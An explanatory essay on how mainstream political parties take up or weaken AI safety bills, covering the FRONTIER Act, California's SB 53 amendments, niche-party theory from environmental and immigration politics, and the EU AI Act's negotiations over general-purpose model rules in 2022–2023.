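# How mainstream political parties take up or weaken AI safety proposals in legislatures

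## What it means for a party to take up or weaken an AI safety proposal

An AI safety proposal is a proposed law aimed at severe harm from the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Since 2021, such proposals have come before legislatures in Europe, North America, Australia and South Korea. Whether they pass, and in what form, depends mostly on the mainstream parties, those that govern or can expect to, because these parties hold the votes in committee and on the floor.

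### What the proposals require

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, contains most of the measures that recur in AI safety proposals. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, a large developer would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay for an annual independent audit of its compliance. It would also have to publish its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), to a new official in the Commerce Department. The very largest developers would also have to retain a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are good enough, which is harder to assess than whether they have followed their own plans. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that poses an imminent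 catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with weapons, commits serious crimes without human oversight, or escapes control.

Some proposals are transparency laws, which only require developers to publish plans and report incidents. These laws give the state no power to approve or stop a model. Other proposals go further and require tests before release, or make developers liable to compensate people their models harm.

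A law of this kind usually identifies the models it covers by a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations in training above which the duties apply. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains. The FRONTIER Act uses 10^26, ten times as many. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, but the same paper calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports the objection that any fixed number may soon be obsolete. A tenfold difference in the threshold can greatly change which models a law covers. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), no known model had crossed 10^26 in early 2025, so a bill drafted then with that threshold alone would have covered nobody at the time.

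Legislatures handle many other AI bills alongside safety proposals. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen others that the governor signed or vetoed in the season when California enacted SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. Bills on deepfakes deal with content, while bills on children's chatbots deal with a product and its users. Bias bills mostly concern employers, lenders and others who use AI to make decisions about people. Jobs and data centres raise questions about economics, land and power supply. The FRONTIER Act separates catastrophic risk from other AI issues in much the same way. It would bar new state duties on catastrophic risk but leave states free to protect minors and to regulate those who deploy and use AI.

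In practice, a single bill often covers several of these subjects. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft act also included provisions on workforce education, fraud and the energy efficiency of data centres. A member who supports a package like that may care about only one part of it, so it is better to track individual clauses than the bill as a whole.

### From mention to enforcement

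A party takes up a proposal in steps: mention, position, bill, law and enforcement. A mention is a speech or a question by one member. A position, such as a manifesto commitment or a leader's statement, commits more people. Then someone sponsors a bill, the legislature passes it, and an agency makes developers comply. Political scientists have several theories of why parties start to take up a new issue. How far a party has gone is a separate question, and there is usually a record of it.

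The FRONTIER Act reached the third step on 23 July 2026, when three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it, according to LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). But individual members of Congress can introduce whatever bills they like, so a bill with sponsors from both parties may not have the support of either party's leadership.

It is even harder to tell where opposition parties stand. Russell, Gover and colleagues, in *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, traced 4,361 amendments to 12 British government bills from 2005 to 2012 and interviewed more than 120 people involved. Almost 90% of the proposals that began with opposition frontbenchers had no discernible effect on the law, and the frontbenchers freely admitted that many were never meant to. Some were meant to make a minister explain a policy, and others to signal what the opposition would do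 in office. An opposition amendment requiring audits of AI developers could therefore reflect the party's position or just be a way to question the minister, and telling which requires reading the debate.

The last step is easy to overlook because the text of the law no longer changes. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), but the incident reports it requires are of little use unless the state's Office of Emergency Services has staff who can interpret them. *Regulation and its Metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) describes research that treats this capacity as part of a policy's strength, since a government can dismantle a policy by withholding resources from the agency that runs it.

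### Five dimensions of dilution

Dilution is a change that makes a proposal weaker than a named earlier version. The change can be to the proposal's coverage, duties, timing, penalties, or effect on other laws.

Four of these correspond to the parts of an ordinary legal rule. Radaelli and Rangoni describe a "grammar of institutions", devised by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, which splits a rule into whom it applies to, whether they must or may act, what the action is, when and where the rule holds, and what happens if they disobey. Coverage is the "whom". Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2011), in *Measuring environmental policy change*, give the example of an emission standard for combustion plants, where lowering the size at which the standard applies means more companies have to comply. A compute or revenue threshold works the same way, and raising it exempts companies.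 Duty combines "must or may" with the action. It can be weakened by softening the verb, from "must" to "must endeavour to", or by making the action so vague that nobody could prove a breach. Timing and penalty correspond to the last two parts of the rule, and a delay can matter more than it seems to if the technology moves quickly.

A grammar of single rules leaves out a bill's effect on other laws. In a federal country, that effect may outweigh the rest because of preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same subject. ChangeLab Solutions, a US non-profit that works on health law, distinguishes a federal "floor", as in the Clean Water Act, which displaces only weaker state standards, from a "ceiling" that states may not exceed. A bill that doesn't mention state law can still displace it, because the Supreme Court has found that federal law can preempt a state law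 that obstructs a federal goal, such as a regulatory ceiling (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, *Federal Preemption*, 2023). So a federal bill may be stronger than any earlier bill in Congress and still leave developers with fewer duties than the states had planned.

Whether a proposal has been weakened depends on the earlier version chosen for comparison. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed how SB 53 had changed since the committee passed it 10-0. The independent audits due to start in 2030 were gone, the revenue threshold for the fuller duties had risen from $100 million to $500 million, the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and cities and counties could no longer regulate frontier models. Compared with the text the committee had passed, the bill was weaker on at least four of the five dimensions. But the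 same committee's earlier analysis shows that the audit duty had itself been added by amendment. Compared with the text before those amendments, the bill had lost no audits, and it was stronger than existing California law in almost every respect.

An invented clause shows how the scoring works. Suppose a federal bill begins like this:

> A developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model must have an independent body test the model for catastrophic risk before release. This section takes effect on 1 January 2027. The penalty for a breach is up to $10 million. States may enforce stricter rules.

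It comes out of committee like this:

> A developer that uses more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train a model must, before release, publish a description of how it tests the model for catastrophic risk. This section takes effect on 1 January 2028. The penalty for a breach is up to $1 million for each day it continues. No state may enforce its own rules on such testing.

With −1 for weaker and +1 for stronger, the scores are:

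| Dimension | As introduced | As amended | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^25 operations | Models above 10^26 | −1 |
| Duty | Outside test | Published account of the developer's own tests | −1 |
| Timing | From 2027 | From 2028 | −1 |
| Penalty | Up to $10 million per breach | Up to $1 million per day | −1 for a breach under ten days, +1 for one over ten |
| Effect on other laws | Stricter state rules survive | No state rules on testing | −1 |

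The words "integer or floating-point" score zero because they only clarify which operations count. The penalty row has no single answer. A sponsor could truthfully tell reporters that the committee had toughened the fine for long breaches, but the rule it enforces is now much easier to meet. In a similar study of clean air laws in 24 countries, Knill and colleagues counted each change as a step up or down and subtracted one total from the other, because they saw no sound way to compare the size of a tax change with that of a change in an emission limit. This method suits hundreds of changes, but for a single clause it would treat a year's delay as equal to the loss of the outside test, so it is better to keep the five scores separate.

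### Corrections and compromises

Most amendments do not belong in such a table. Of the government amendments that Russell and colleagues examined, 69% had little policy substance. The amount of rewriting is also a poor guide to which amendments matter. *Mapping Mutations in Legislation* (Dixon and Jones, 2018) uses a technique from genetics to compare successive versions of British bills. It measures change as the number of lines added and deleted, divided by the total number of added, deleted and unchanged lines. Changing "must" to "may" in one line of a 500-line bill can make a duty optional, but it counts as one deletion and one addition against 499 unchanged lines, or 0.4%. Renaming the regulator might change forty lines without altering anyone's obligations. Whether an amendment is a technical correction depends on whether any developer would have to do something different, or do it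 sooner or at greater risk, under one text than under the other.

A compromise is harder to identify, because the same wording could also be a surrender. Both weaken the text, but a compromise wins over someone whose agreement the bill needed. The evidence for this is in vote counts and in opponents' stated positions before and after the change. SB 53 didn't appear to need more votes when it was narrowed, as the state Senate had already passed it 37-0. The governor's signature was probably what remained in doubt, since he had vetoed a predecessor, SB 1047, the year before. The committee attributed the changes to "opposition concerns". Several trade associations still objected afterward, though the committee's analysts warned that some advocates' positions might not reflect the latest text.

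### Where the text changes

A bill normally goes first to a committee, which examines its clauses in detail, and then to the floor, where the whole chamber votes. In most of the systems covered here, a second chamber repeats the process. A president or governor may then sign or veto the result. A veto point is any stage at which one actor can stop or reshape the bill, and the number of real veto points varies widely between systems.

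When a British government has a disciplined majority, there are few points at which others can change a bill against its wishes. A Commons committee has about 20 members, chosen in proportion to party strength, so the government wins votes there as it does on the floor. In the sample that Russell and colleagues studied, Parliament agreed to 839 of the 886 amendments that ministers proposed. It agreed to 125 of the other 3,475 and later reversed 99 of those. These figures overstate ministers' control, since 60% of the substantive government amendments followed pressure from other parliamentarians, and the government has no majority in the House of Lords. Still, a government that wants a weaker AI bill can usually write one before Parliament sees anything, or not write one at all, so there may be no public draft against which to measure the weakening.

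The United States separates the executive from the legislature, and different parties may control the House, the Senate and the presidency. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and either could stall it by not acting. Members can try to get past these obstacles by attaching a measure to an unrelated must-pass bill, one that is almost certain to become law. The standard example is the annual defence bill, which lawyers and journalists generally class as "must pass", as Chuzi (2020) notes in *Defense Lawmaking*. By fiscal year 2025, Congress had enacted one for 64 years running, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). That year's bill ran to 794 pages, so a vote for it is poor evidence of what a member thinks about an AI clause in it. The bill's documents are more useful evidence, because each version has an official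 name, from "introduced" through "reported" and "engrossed" to "enrolled". When negotiators from the two chambers settle a final text, their explanatory statement also lists the provisions they left out.

In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must agree on an identical text. They mostly do so in trilogues, which are closed negotiations among the three institutions. There were 973 such meetings between 2019 and 2024, according to *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025). The negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the provisional compromise. Comparing the columns is an ideal way to measure how far each position was weakened, but the institutions tend to release the document late. Each political group in the Parliament, an alliance of national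 parties, may send a member to the talks, but no published roll call shows which group gave up which clause. The full Parliament then votes on the finished deal. Members can in principle amend it, which would reopen the negotiation with the Council, but they seldom do.

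## When parties adopted earlier new issues, from the environment to digital rights

AI safety has been before legislatures for only about five years, so most of what political scientists know about when parties take up new issues comes from earlier issues, especially the environment and immigration. In Western Europe, small parties became known for these two issues, and the main theories are about how large parties reacted. Political scientists call these small parties "niche parties" because they campaign on a narrow issue that doesn't fit the usual economic divide between left and right.

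### Three responses to a small party

Meguid (2005) argues in *Competition Between Unequals* that niche parties succeed or fail mainly because of how large parties treat them. A large party can ignore the niche party's issue (a dismissive response), oppose the niche party's position (adversarial) or adopt it (accommodative).

Earlier theories placed parties and voters along a line and had each voter choose the nearest party, so the Greens competed only with their neighbours. Meguid added that a large party anywhere on the line can also change an issue's salience, which is how much it counts when people decide how to vote, and its ownership, which is the reputation a party has among voters for handling it best. When a large party ignores the environment, fewer people base their vote on it. Democratic Audit's *When are Green parties successful?* (2018) explains that opposing the Greens brings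 the issue more media attention and makes them the obvious choice for voters who care about the environment. Adopting the Greens' position also draws attention to the issue, but it gives those voters a bigger party that might govern.

Suppose a country has 100 voters, a large Left party, a large Right party and a small Green party. Eighty of the voters never vote on the environment, and of these, 37 choose Left and 43 choose Right. The other 20 care about the environment but vote on it only if the campaign brings it to mind. Otherwise, 15 of them vote Left and 5 vote Right. Among both the 15 and the 5, 20% vote on the environment when both large parties ignore it, 60% when one talks about it, and 80% when both do. People who vote on the environment choose the Greens unless Left has adopted the Greens' position. If it has, three-quarters of them choose Left if it has a credible record, and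 a quarter if it doesn't.

| What the large parties do | Left | Right | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore the issue | 49 | 47 | 4 |
| Right opposes the Greens, Left ignores the issue | 43 | 45 | 12 |
| Right opposes the Greens, Left adopts their position credibly | 52 | 44 | 4 |
| Left adopts the position credibly, Right ignores the issue | 52 | 45 | 3 |
| Left adopts the position without credibility, Right ignores the issue | 46 | 45 | 9 |

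Right has a reason to attack the Greens even though few of its own voters are tempted by them. If it attacks, it loses two votes but Left loses six, which puts Right in the lead. The attack backfires if Left responds by adopting the issue credibly. But if Left adopts the issue and few people believe it, Left ends up with fewer votes than if it had kept quiet.

Large parties have both promoted a small party to hurt a rival and taken over a small party's issue. In the US presidential election of 2000, most of the votes for the Green candidate, Ralph Nader, came from the Democratic side, and the Republican Leadership Council paid for television ads praising his environmental record. *Why New Political Parties Sizzle or Fizzle* (2008), a University of Rochester article about Meguid's book *Party Competition between Unequals* (2008), credits this tactic with tipping the election, though many things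 could have tipped such a close contest. In Britain, Green candidates averaged 8% in the county elections of May 1989, according to the book, and won 14.9% in the European election a month later. Both large parties then tried to look greener, Labour eventually took over the issue, and the Greens declined. Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway, because small parties often do better when less is at stake.

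Accommodation can also go beyond campaign promises. *Party Competition between Unequals* describes how Edward Heath's Conservative government responded to losing voters to the anti-immigrant National Front by adopting proposals for tighter immigration controls as early as 1973.

Meguid's statistical test covered green and radical-right parties in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000. Party strategy explained their votes better than electoral systems or social conditions did. In *Fertile soil*, Grant and Tilley (2018) summarize the finding that a niche party's vote was about six percentage points higher when both large parties opposed it. They add that no pair of large parties opposed the Greens together in the period Meguid studied, so the prediction remained untested for green parties.

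Grant and Tilley tested Meguid's result on 347 elections in 32 countries between 1970 and 2015 and mostly failed to reproduce it. The large parties' strategies made no clear difference to the overall level of the Green vote. In a second model, which predicted changes in that vote, the Greens did better when both large parties adopted their issue than when both opposed it, the reverse of Meguid's prediction.

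The age of the Green party may explain the difference. Many of Meguid's cases were new parties, while the larger dataset includes many established ones. Grant and Tilley estimate that accommodation by a large party changes the Green vote by −1.38 + 0.44*n* percentage points, where *n* is the number of national elections the Greens have contested. The Greens therefore lose about 0.9 points at their first election and gain about 1.3 at their sixth, with the effect turning positive just after the third. The estimate of the early loss is fairly imprecise, but the pattern is plausible, because a new party has little reputation to protect it from imitators, while an established one benefits when everybody talks about its issue.

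The two studies also measured strategy somewhat differently. Meguid corrected some of the codes using other sources, while Grant and Tilley relied on manifestos alone. They used Meguid's rules, which class a party as dismissive if it gives less than 5% of its manifesto to green issues, or if its statements for and against the Greens' side are close to evenly split. For example, a party that gives 10% of its manifesto to green issues would be accommodative if 61% of those statements favoured the Greens' side, but dismissive if 59% did. Praise for free markets counts as opposition to the Greens, even when the party doesn't intend it that way.

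### Issue ownership and the dispute over green parties

The idea of issue ownership is older than Meguid's theory. In 1983, Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie argued that parties mostly talk past each other, each stressing the issues on which it has an advantage. John Petrocik developed the idea in 1996 with a study of the 1980 US presidential election. In his version, a party campaigns to focus voters on the issues it owns. The political scientist William Riker drew the corollary that when one side has an advantage on an issue, the other side drops it.

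A green party's success could make large parties talk less about the environment if any attention to the subject helps the Greens. In *Going green* (2013), Spoon, Hobolt and de Vries expected other parties to respond when the Greens threatened their votes and when political and economic conditions made the environment a potential vote winner. They used manifestos from 19 Western European countries between 1980 and 2010, and found that other parties gave the environment more space when green parties were successful. In *Niche Party Success and Mainstream Party Policy Shifts* (2014), Abou-Chadi studied 16 Western European countries over almost the same period and found that mainstream parties gave the environment less space when green parties were successful.

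Both studies rely on the Comparative Manifesto Project, whose coders split each manifesto into short statements and sort them into 56 categories. Abou-Chadi separated how much a party talked about a subject from which side it took. If *E* is the percentage of a manifesto that favours environmental protection and *P* the percentage that favours productivity, then

salience = *E* + *P*, and position = (*E* − *P*) / (*E* + *P*).

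A manifesto with 6% on the environment and 2% on productivity has a salience of 8 and a position of 0.5. If the party halves both percentages at the next election, its salience falls to 4 while its position stays at 0.5.

Large parties tended to give the environment less attention in their manifestos when green parties grew. For each extra percentage point the Greens had won at the previous election, the issue's salience in those manifestos fell by about 0.46 points, while the parties' positions on it did not change significantly. The effect was also negative when counting only statements in favour of the environment. Parties on the left cut back too, though those further to the right did so more.

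Large parties reacted to the radical right in the opposite way. As radical-right parties grew, large parties talked more about multiculturalism, which Abou-Chadi used as a proxy for immigration, and took more restrictive positions. Parties that had just lost votes shifted the most.

Abou-Chadi explains the contrast partly by issue ownership. In surveys from six countries, 42% of people who named the environment as one of the two most important problems thought a green party was best able to deal with it, though only about 6% of respondents named the environment. Of those who named immigration, 16% said the same of a radical-right party. Voters also disagree about how much immigration there should be, whereas almost everyone wants a clean environment and parties compete over who can deliver it. A centre-right party that takes a restrictive line on immigration may win over people who are left-wing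 on economics but conservative on immigration, and it may later need the radical right as a coalition partner.

The conflict with Spoon, Hobolt and de Vries comes mostly from a difference in method. In a country where the public cares a lot about the environment, the Greens will probably do well and other parties will probably talk about the subject, even if neither influences the other. A comparison across countries can make this look like a response to the Greens. Abou-Chadi's design is stronger on this point because it follows each party over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries.

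Reverse causation is harder to rule out, because in Meguid's theory large parties influence small ones. Abou-Chadi checked whether large parties' manifestos predicted the niche vote at the next election. More attention to the environment was followed by a higher Green vote, so reverse causation cannot explain why a higher Green vote was followed by less attention. But more attention to immigration was also followed by a higher radical-right vote, so Abou-Chadi treats that link as only a correlation.

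Parties may also talk about an issue because voters care about it, as *Who responds?* found using manifestos and surveys. Curini and Pinto, in *Spatial contagion and party competition on environmental issue salience*, argued that parties also copy one another. If one party responds to public concern, its rivals have to match it or risk ceding the issue to it, and their response puts pressure on the first party in turn. Across 127 European elections between 2002 and 2021, they found that parties did copy one another, and more strongly where no green party stood. Those elections may be the more useful comparison for AI safety, where voters have no obvious party to turn to.

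These theories treat a party as a single actor, which suits the US Congress less well because its members run their own campaigns. In *Issue Politics in Congress* (2005), Tracy Sulkin compared the issues challengers stressed in House and Senate races with what the winners later did in office. Winners regularly took up their defeated challengers' issues. Sulkin also explains this by electoral threat, since acting on an issue deprives the next challenger of it, but here the threat comes from an individual challenger in one district or state and doesn't require a new party.

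### Digital issues

Digital policy is closer to AI in subject and has had its own niche parties. Pirate parties campaigned on internet freedom, copyright and privacy. Helmer, in *Is Digitalisation an Issue in Party Competition?*, describes their electoral success as short-lived. By 2017, the German Pirates had lost all the state parliament seats they had won in 2011 and 2012.

German parties kept writing more about digital policy. König and Siewert counted 571 sentences on it in the 2013 federal manifestos of the parties they studied, 831 in 2017 and 1,389 in 2021. Longer manifestos could account for part of the rise. Fear of the Pirate Party is unlikely to explain the rest, because it was no longer taking many votes from other parties.

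König and Wenzelburger (2019) argue in *Why parties take up digitization in their manifestos* that committing to a marginal issue like digitalisation is risky while voters care more about other things, so parties take it up when doing so carries little political risk. They expected a party to give digitalisation more space if it could point to its own record in government, if it had more to lose from the status quo, and if the subject fit its existing programme. A party that already campaigns on economic growth, for instance, can promise faster broadband without persuading its supporters of anything new. In *On digital front-runners and late-comers*, Siewert and König (2019) also asked why parties in German state elections between 2010 and 2018 engaged with digitalisation although it was neither salient nor politicised.

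Digitalisation is easier for parties to adopt than AI safety, though. They can present most of it as investment or better services, and few organised interests object to broadband. A law that makes AI developers pay for audits imposes costs on identifiable companies, while its main benefit is preventing a disaster. A party could write a great deal about AI and growth but still oppose every safety bill, and counting its sentences on digital issues would not reveal that opposition.

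### What manifestos leave out

Manifestos are convenient to study because nearly every European party publishes one before each election, and researchers can code them all the same way. But a manifesto records at most a party's position, which is only the second step from mention to enforcement. A governing party can promise an AI law and never introduce it, or leave AI out of its manifesto and then legislate after an accident. Manifestos also contain very little evidence of dilution, because it happens in clauses that no manifesto would include.

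The timing of party manifestos is also a problem. A party may publish one every four or five years, while frontier models change much faster. Parliamentary speeches are more frequent, which is one reason researchers have used them to study how AI is discussed in 33 parliaments. In the United States, committee votes, amendments and vetoes are better evidence of a party's conduct than its platform.

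A change in a manifesto doesn't show why the party made it, since fear of a rival, a shift in public opinion or a new leader could all lead to the same wording. The evidence is often better for AI bills, because sponsors explain their amendments and companies publish their objections, though both have reasons to describe their motives favorably.

### Four conditions for uptake

Research on older issues suggests four conditions that make a party more likely to take up an AI safety proposal, though none guarantees it.

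A party has more reason to act on an issue if a rival could take votes from it over that issue. The evidence is mixed even for the environment, where the Greens' success may have led large parties to talk about the issue less. If electoral threat matters for AI safety, parties or members should act after a challenger raises the subject or polls show it affecting votes, and members in safe seats should act less. If the members in the safest seats lead, they probably have another reason.

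**Fit with the party's reputation** Parties prefer issues that strengthen a reputation they already have with voters. A centre-left party known for consumer protection could present audits as product safety, and a centre-right party known for defence could present tests for weapons risks as national security. Because a fit is easy to find after the fact, the evidence for a party's reputation has to predate the AI bill. Reputation does not explain adoption if parties with opposite reputations take up the same clause equally readily and defend it in the same terms.

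**Low cost to supporters and donors.** Grant and Tilley cite research showing that voters who think the economy is weak punish governing parties more severely when they associate those parties with environmental policies. An AI safety law could carry a similar penalty if voters believe it will cost jobs. Including donors extends the argument beyond these studies, since neither Abou-Chadi nor Grant and Tilley included donations in their models. If the condition holds, parties will first drop the duties their own backers oppose, and a duty to publish a safety plan will survive more often than liability or outside approval. A party keeping an expensive duty over its donors' objections would be evidence against the condition.

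Parties may be more likely to act on a new issue when an event or procedure forces a decision. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, large parties gave about 1.9 percentage points more of their manifestos to the subjects in Abou-Chadi's environmental measure, other things being equal. That figure compares the whole period after the accident with the years before it, so other changes could have contributed. Procedures can also force decisions. A governor who receives a bill has to sign it, veto it or let it become law, and party leaders have to decide whether an AI clause stays in a must-pass bill. If so, parties should act close to such events or deadlines, and proposals without one should stay in committee. But a deadline can lead to a weaker law as easily as a stronger one.

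### When no AI safety party wins seats

Electoral threat is the hardest of the four conditions to apply, because no AI safety party is taking seats from anyone. In the invented country, without a Green party, Left wins by 52 votes to 48 when both large parties ignore the environment. If Left adopts the issue and everyone who votes on it chooses Left, it gains only three votes, all from Right, because the others were already voting Left. If the policy also drives four of Left's other supporters to Right, Left loses more votes than it gains. Without a small party, the issue is therefore safer to ignore, but also safer to adopt, since no rival is already associated with it. The risk of losing existing supporters matters more, and a few objections may be enough to stop a party.

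Pressure to take up AI safety could also come from sources other than a small party. The other large party could supply it, as Curini and Pinto's results suggest, but only if voters care enough about AI safety to make copying worthwhile. Sulkin's work suggests that in the United States it could come from challengers in individual races, and a primary challenge can threaten even a member whose seat is safe in the general election. Donors can have a similar effect if they are willing to fund a challenger because of a member's vote on AI.

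Campaign groups might partly substitute for a niche party. *Niche parties and social movements* draws on 74 interviews with leading figures in Green and Pirate parties and the movements around them in Sweden and Germany. During campaigns, the movements organised protests that made their issues more salient, and they told the parties' core voters how those parties had performed. An AI safety group can do the same to a large party, but its supporters have no party of their own to switch to, so the threat of losing their votes is credible only if they would stay at home or vote for the other side.

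## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models, 2021 to 2025

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI. The Act would ban a few uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones and leave most others alone. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a chatbot that can write an essay, a computer program or a phishing email is hard to place in any of these categories because it has no single purpose. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Governments and party groups fought over several versions of such rules before Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 with a chapter on these models, including extra duties for the most capable ones.

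### Article 4b and Article 28b

The national governments in the Council moved first. France, which held the Council's rotating presidency in early 2022, had drafted requirements for general-purpose systems by May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Eighteen months later, France led the opposition to binding rules on models.

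The Council settled its position in December 2022. Its Article 4b applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that might become part of them. But the European Commission's *Council of EU* explains that the Commission would first have to specify how, in an implementing act (detailed rules that it adopts after a law has passed). Bitkom (2022), a German industry association, objected that lawmakers should not leave such a central question to administrators. *Byte by byte*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, also criticized the delay and blamed it on lobbying by large technology companies. The group opposes corporate influence in Brussels, so its reports are advocacy, but they contain documents and meeting counts that are hard to find elsewhere.

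OpenAI released ChatGPT less than a week before the Council adopted its position. By January 2023, when Parliament was still working on its own position, the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Members had already been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, but ChatGPT made the subject much harder to postpone.

In the European Parliament, a rapporteur drafts Parliament's position on a law and leads the negotiations over it. The AI Act had two rapporteurs because two committees shared the work. Brando Benifei, an Italian, belonged to the Socialists and Democrats, the main centre-left group. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian, belonged to the liberal group Renew. In March 2023 they proposed classifying as high-risk any system that could write complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, objected that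 this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all".

Parliament dropped the idea. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this to lobbying, and counts 67 meetings on AI that members reported in March, the most in any month that year. Voss's objection is also reasonable, since a tool for drafting birthday cards would have had to meet the same requirements as one for screening job applicants. The meeting counts show who had access to members but not which argument persuaded them.

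Article 28b replaced the high-risk label with duties on the developers of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. In the text that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, a developer had to meet these duties before putting a model on the market, even if it gave the model away under an open-source licence. It had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document any that remained;
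- check its training data for bias and suitability;
- test the model for safety, cybersecurity, predictability and "corrigibility", which roughly means that people can correct it;
- write instructions for the companies that build on the model, and keep its technical documentation for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of models that generate text, images or video would also have had to guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

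Parliament's Article 28b would have required the developer of a language model to test it and reduce its risks even if nobody had yet used it for anything high-risk. Under Article 4b, the developer's duties would have depended on whether the system might end up in a high-risk product, and on rules that the Commission had yet to write. Parliament's version was therefore much closer to an AI safety proposal, although it covered many risks besides catastrophic ones and had no compute threshold.

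### The three-government paper

The trilogue began after the June vote. By autumn, Parliament and the Spanish government, then negotiating for the Council, supported a tiered approach with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. According to *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023), these rules included red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and outside audits after release.

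Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting together on 10 November because Spain no longer had a clear negotiating mandate. France and Germany had asked for the approach to models to be withdrawn. Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, said he would have put the Act's chances that day at 0% or 10%. A few days later he put the chance of finishing before the 2024 European elections at about even, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

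On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, and they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities, its limits and its results on tests for bias and security. An AI governance body could check these cards. The three governments opposed any sanctions at first, but the EU could set them up after an observation period and an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the code and didn't correct the problem. They also rejected a two-tier approach, so the most capable models would have had no extra duties. Fortune (2023) explained that the law would cover the ChatGPT app but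 not GPT-4, the model underneath it.

The three governments feared that rules on models would hold back European developers that were trying to catch up with American ones. Bareis replied that the governments' plan would shift compliance and liability costs from a few large developers to the thousands of businesses and public agencies that build on their models. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, welcomed rules on foundation models for the same reason. But 15 industry associations led by CCIA Europe, whose members include large technology companies, had asked in September for rules on high-risk applications only.

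Two European developers stood to gain from the three governments' position. Mistral, in Paris, was a few months old and had 22 employees. Its main lobbyist was its co-founder Cédric O, formerly France's secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, O had called for more regulation of AI. In 2023 he helped to organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage competitiveness. Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had SAP and Bosch among its investors. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), the company had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat in August. In lobbying papers obtained by LobbyControl, another campaign group, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models, which was also the three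 governments' position.

The governments' paper matches the company's argument, which suggests the company influenced it, but ministers had their own reasons to want a national AI champion. In April 2023, before those 12 meetings, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry more visible on AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage.

The paper also divided parties internally. Germany's coalition consisted of Social Democrats, Greens and liberal Free Democrats, whose members in Brussels sat with the Socialists and Democrats, the Greens and Renew. All three groups had voted almost unanimously for Parliament's version in June. But according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), Volker Wissing, the Free Democrat in charge of digital affairs, told Reuters that "we need to regulate the applications and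 not the technology", and Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary, defended the paper as a balance between opportunity and risk. President Macron's party belonged to Renew, as did Tudorache. The split was therefore more between ministers and members of Parliament than between left and right, and treating each party as a single actor would hide it. The most likely reason for the split is that ministers answer for jobs and investment at home, and the cost of the rules fell on companies they were trying to promote.

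### Parliament's reply and the December compromise

A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Three days before the paper came out, Benifei had acknowledged that moving the rules from the Act to implementing acts might end the deadlock, but said that Parliament didn't want to delegate them, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

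By 27 November, Parliament's negotiators had offered to accept a code of conduct if the Act itself contained basic duties for all models and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models that posed systemic risks. The Spanish presidency answered that it did not intend to go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

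A day later, Spain sent the other governments a draft that went further. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) contains the full text. Spain described the obligations as "very limited", but the draft wrote them into the law. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate it, document it and respect EU copyright law. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. They could show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission had approved, or by other means that satisfied the Commission. A model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and to have a wide reach if at least 10,000 business users in the EU had registered for it.

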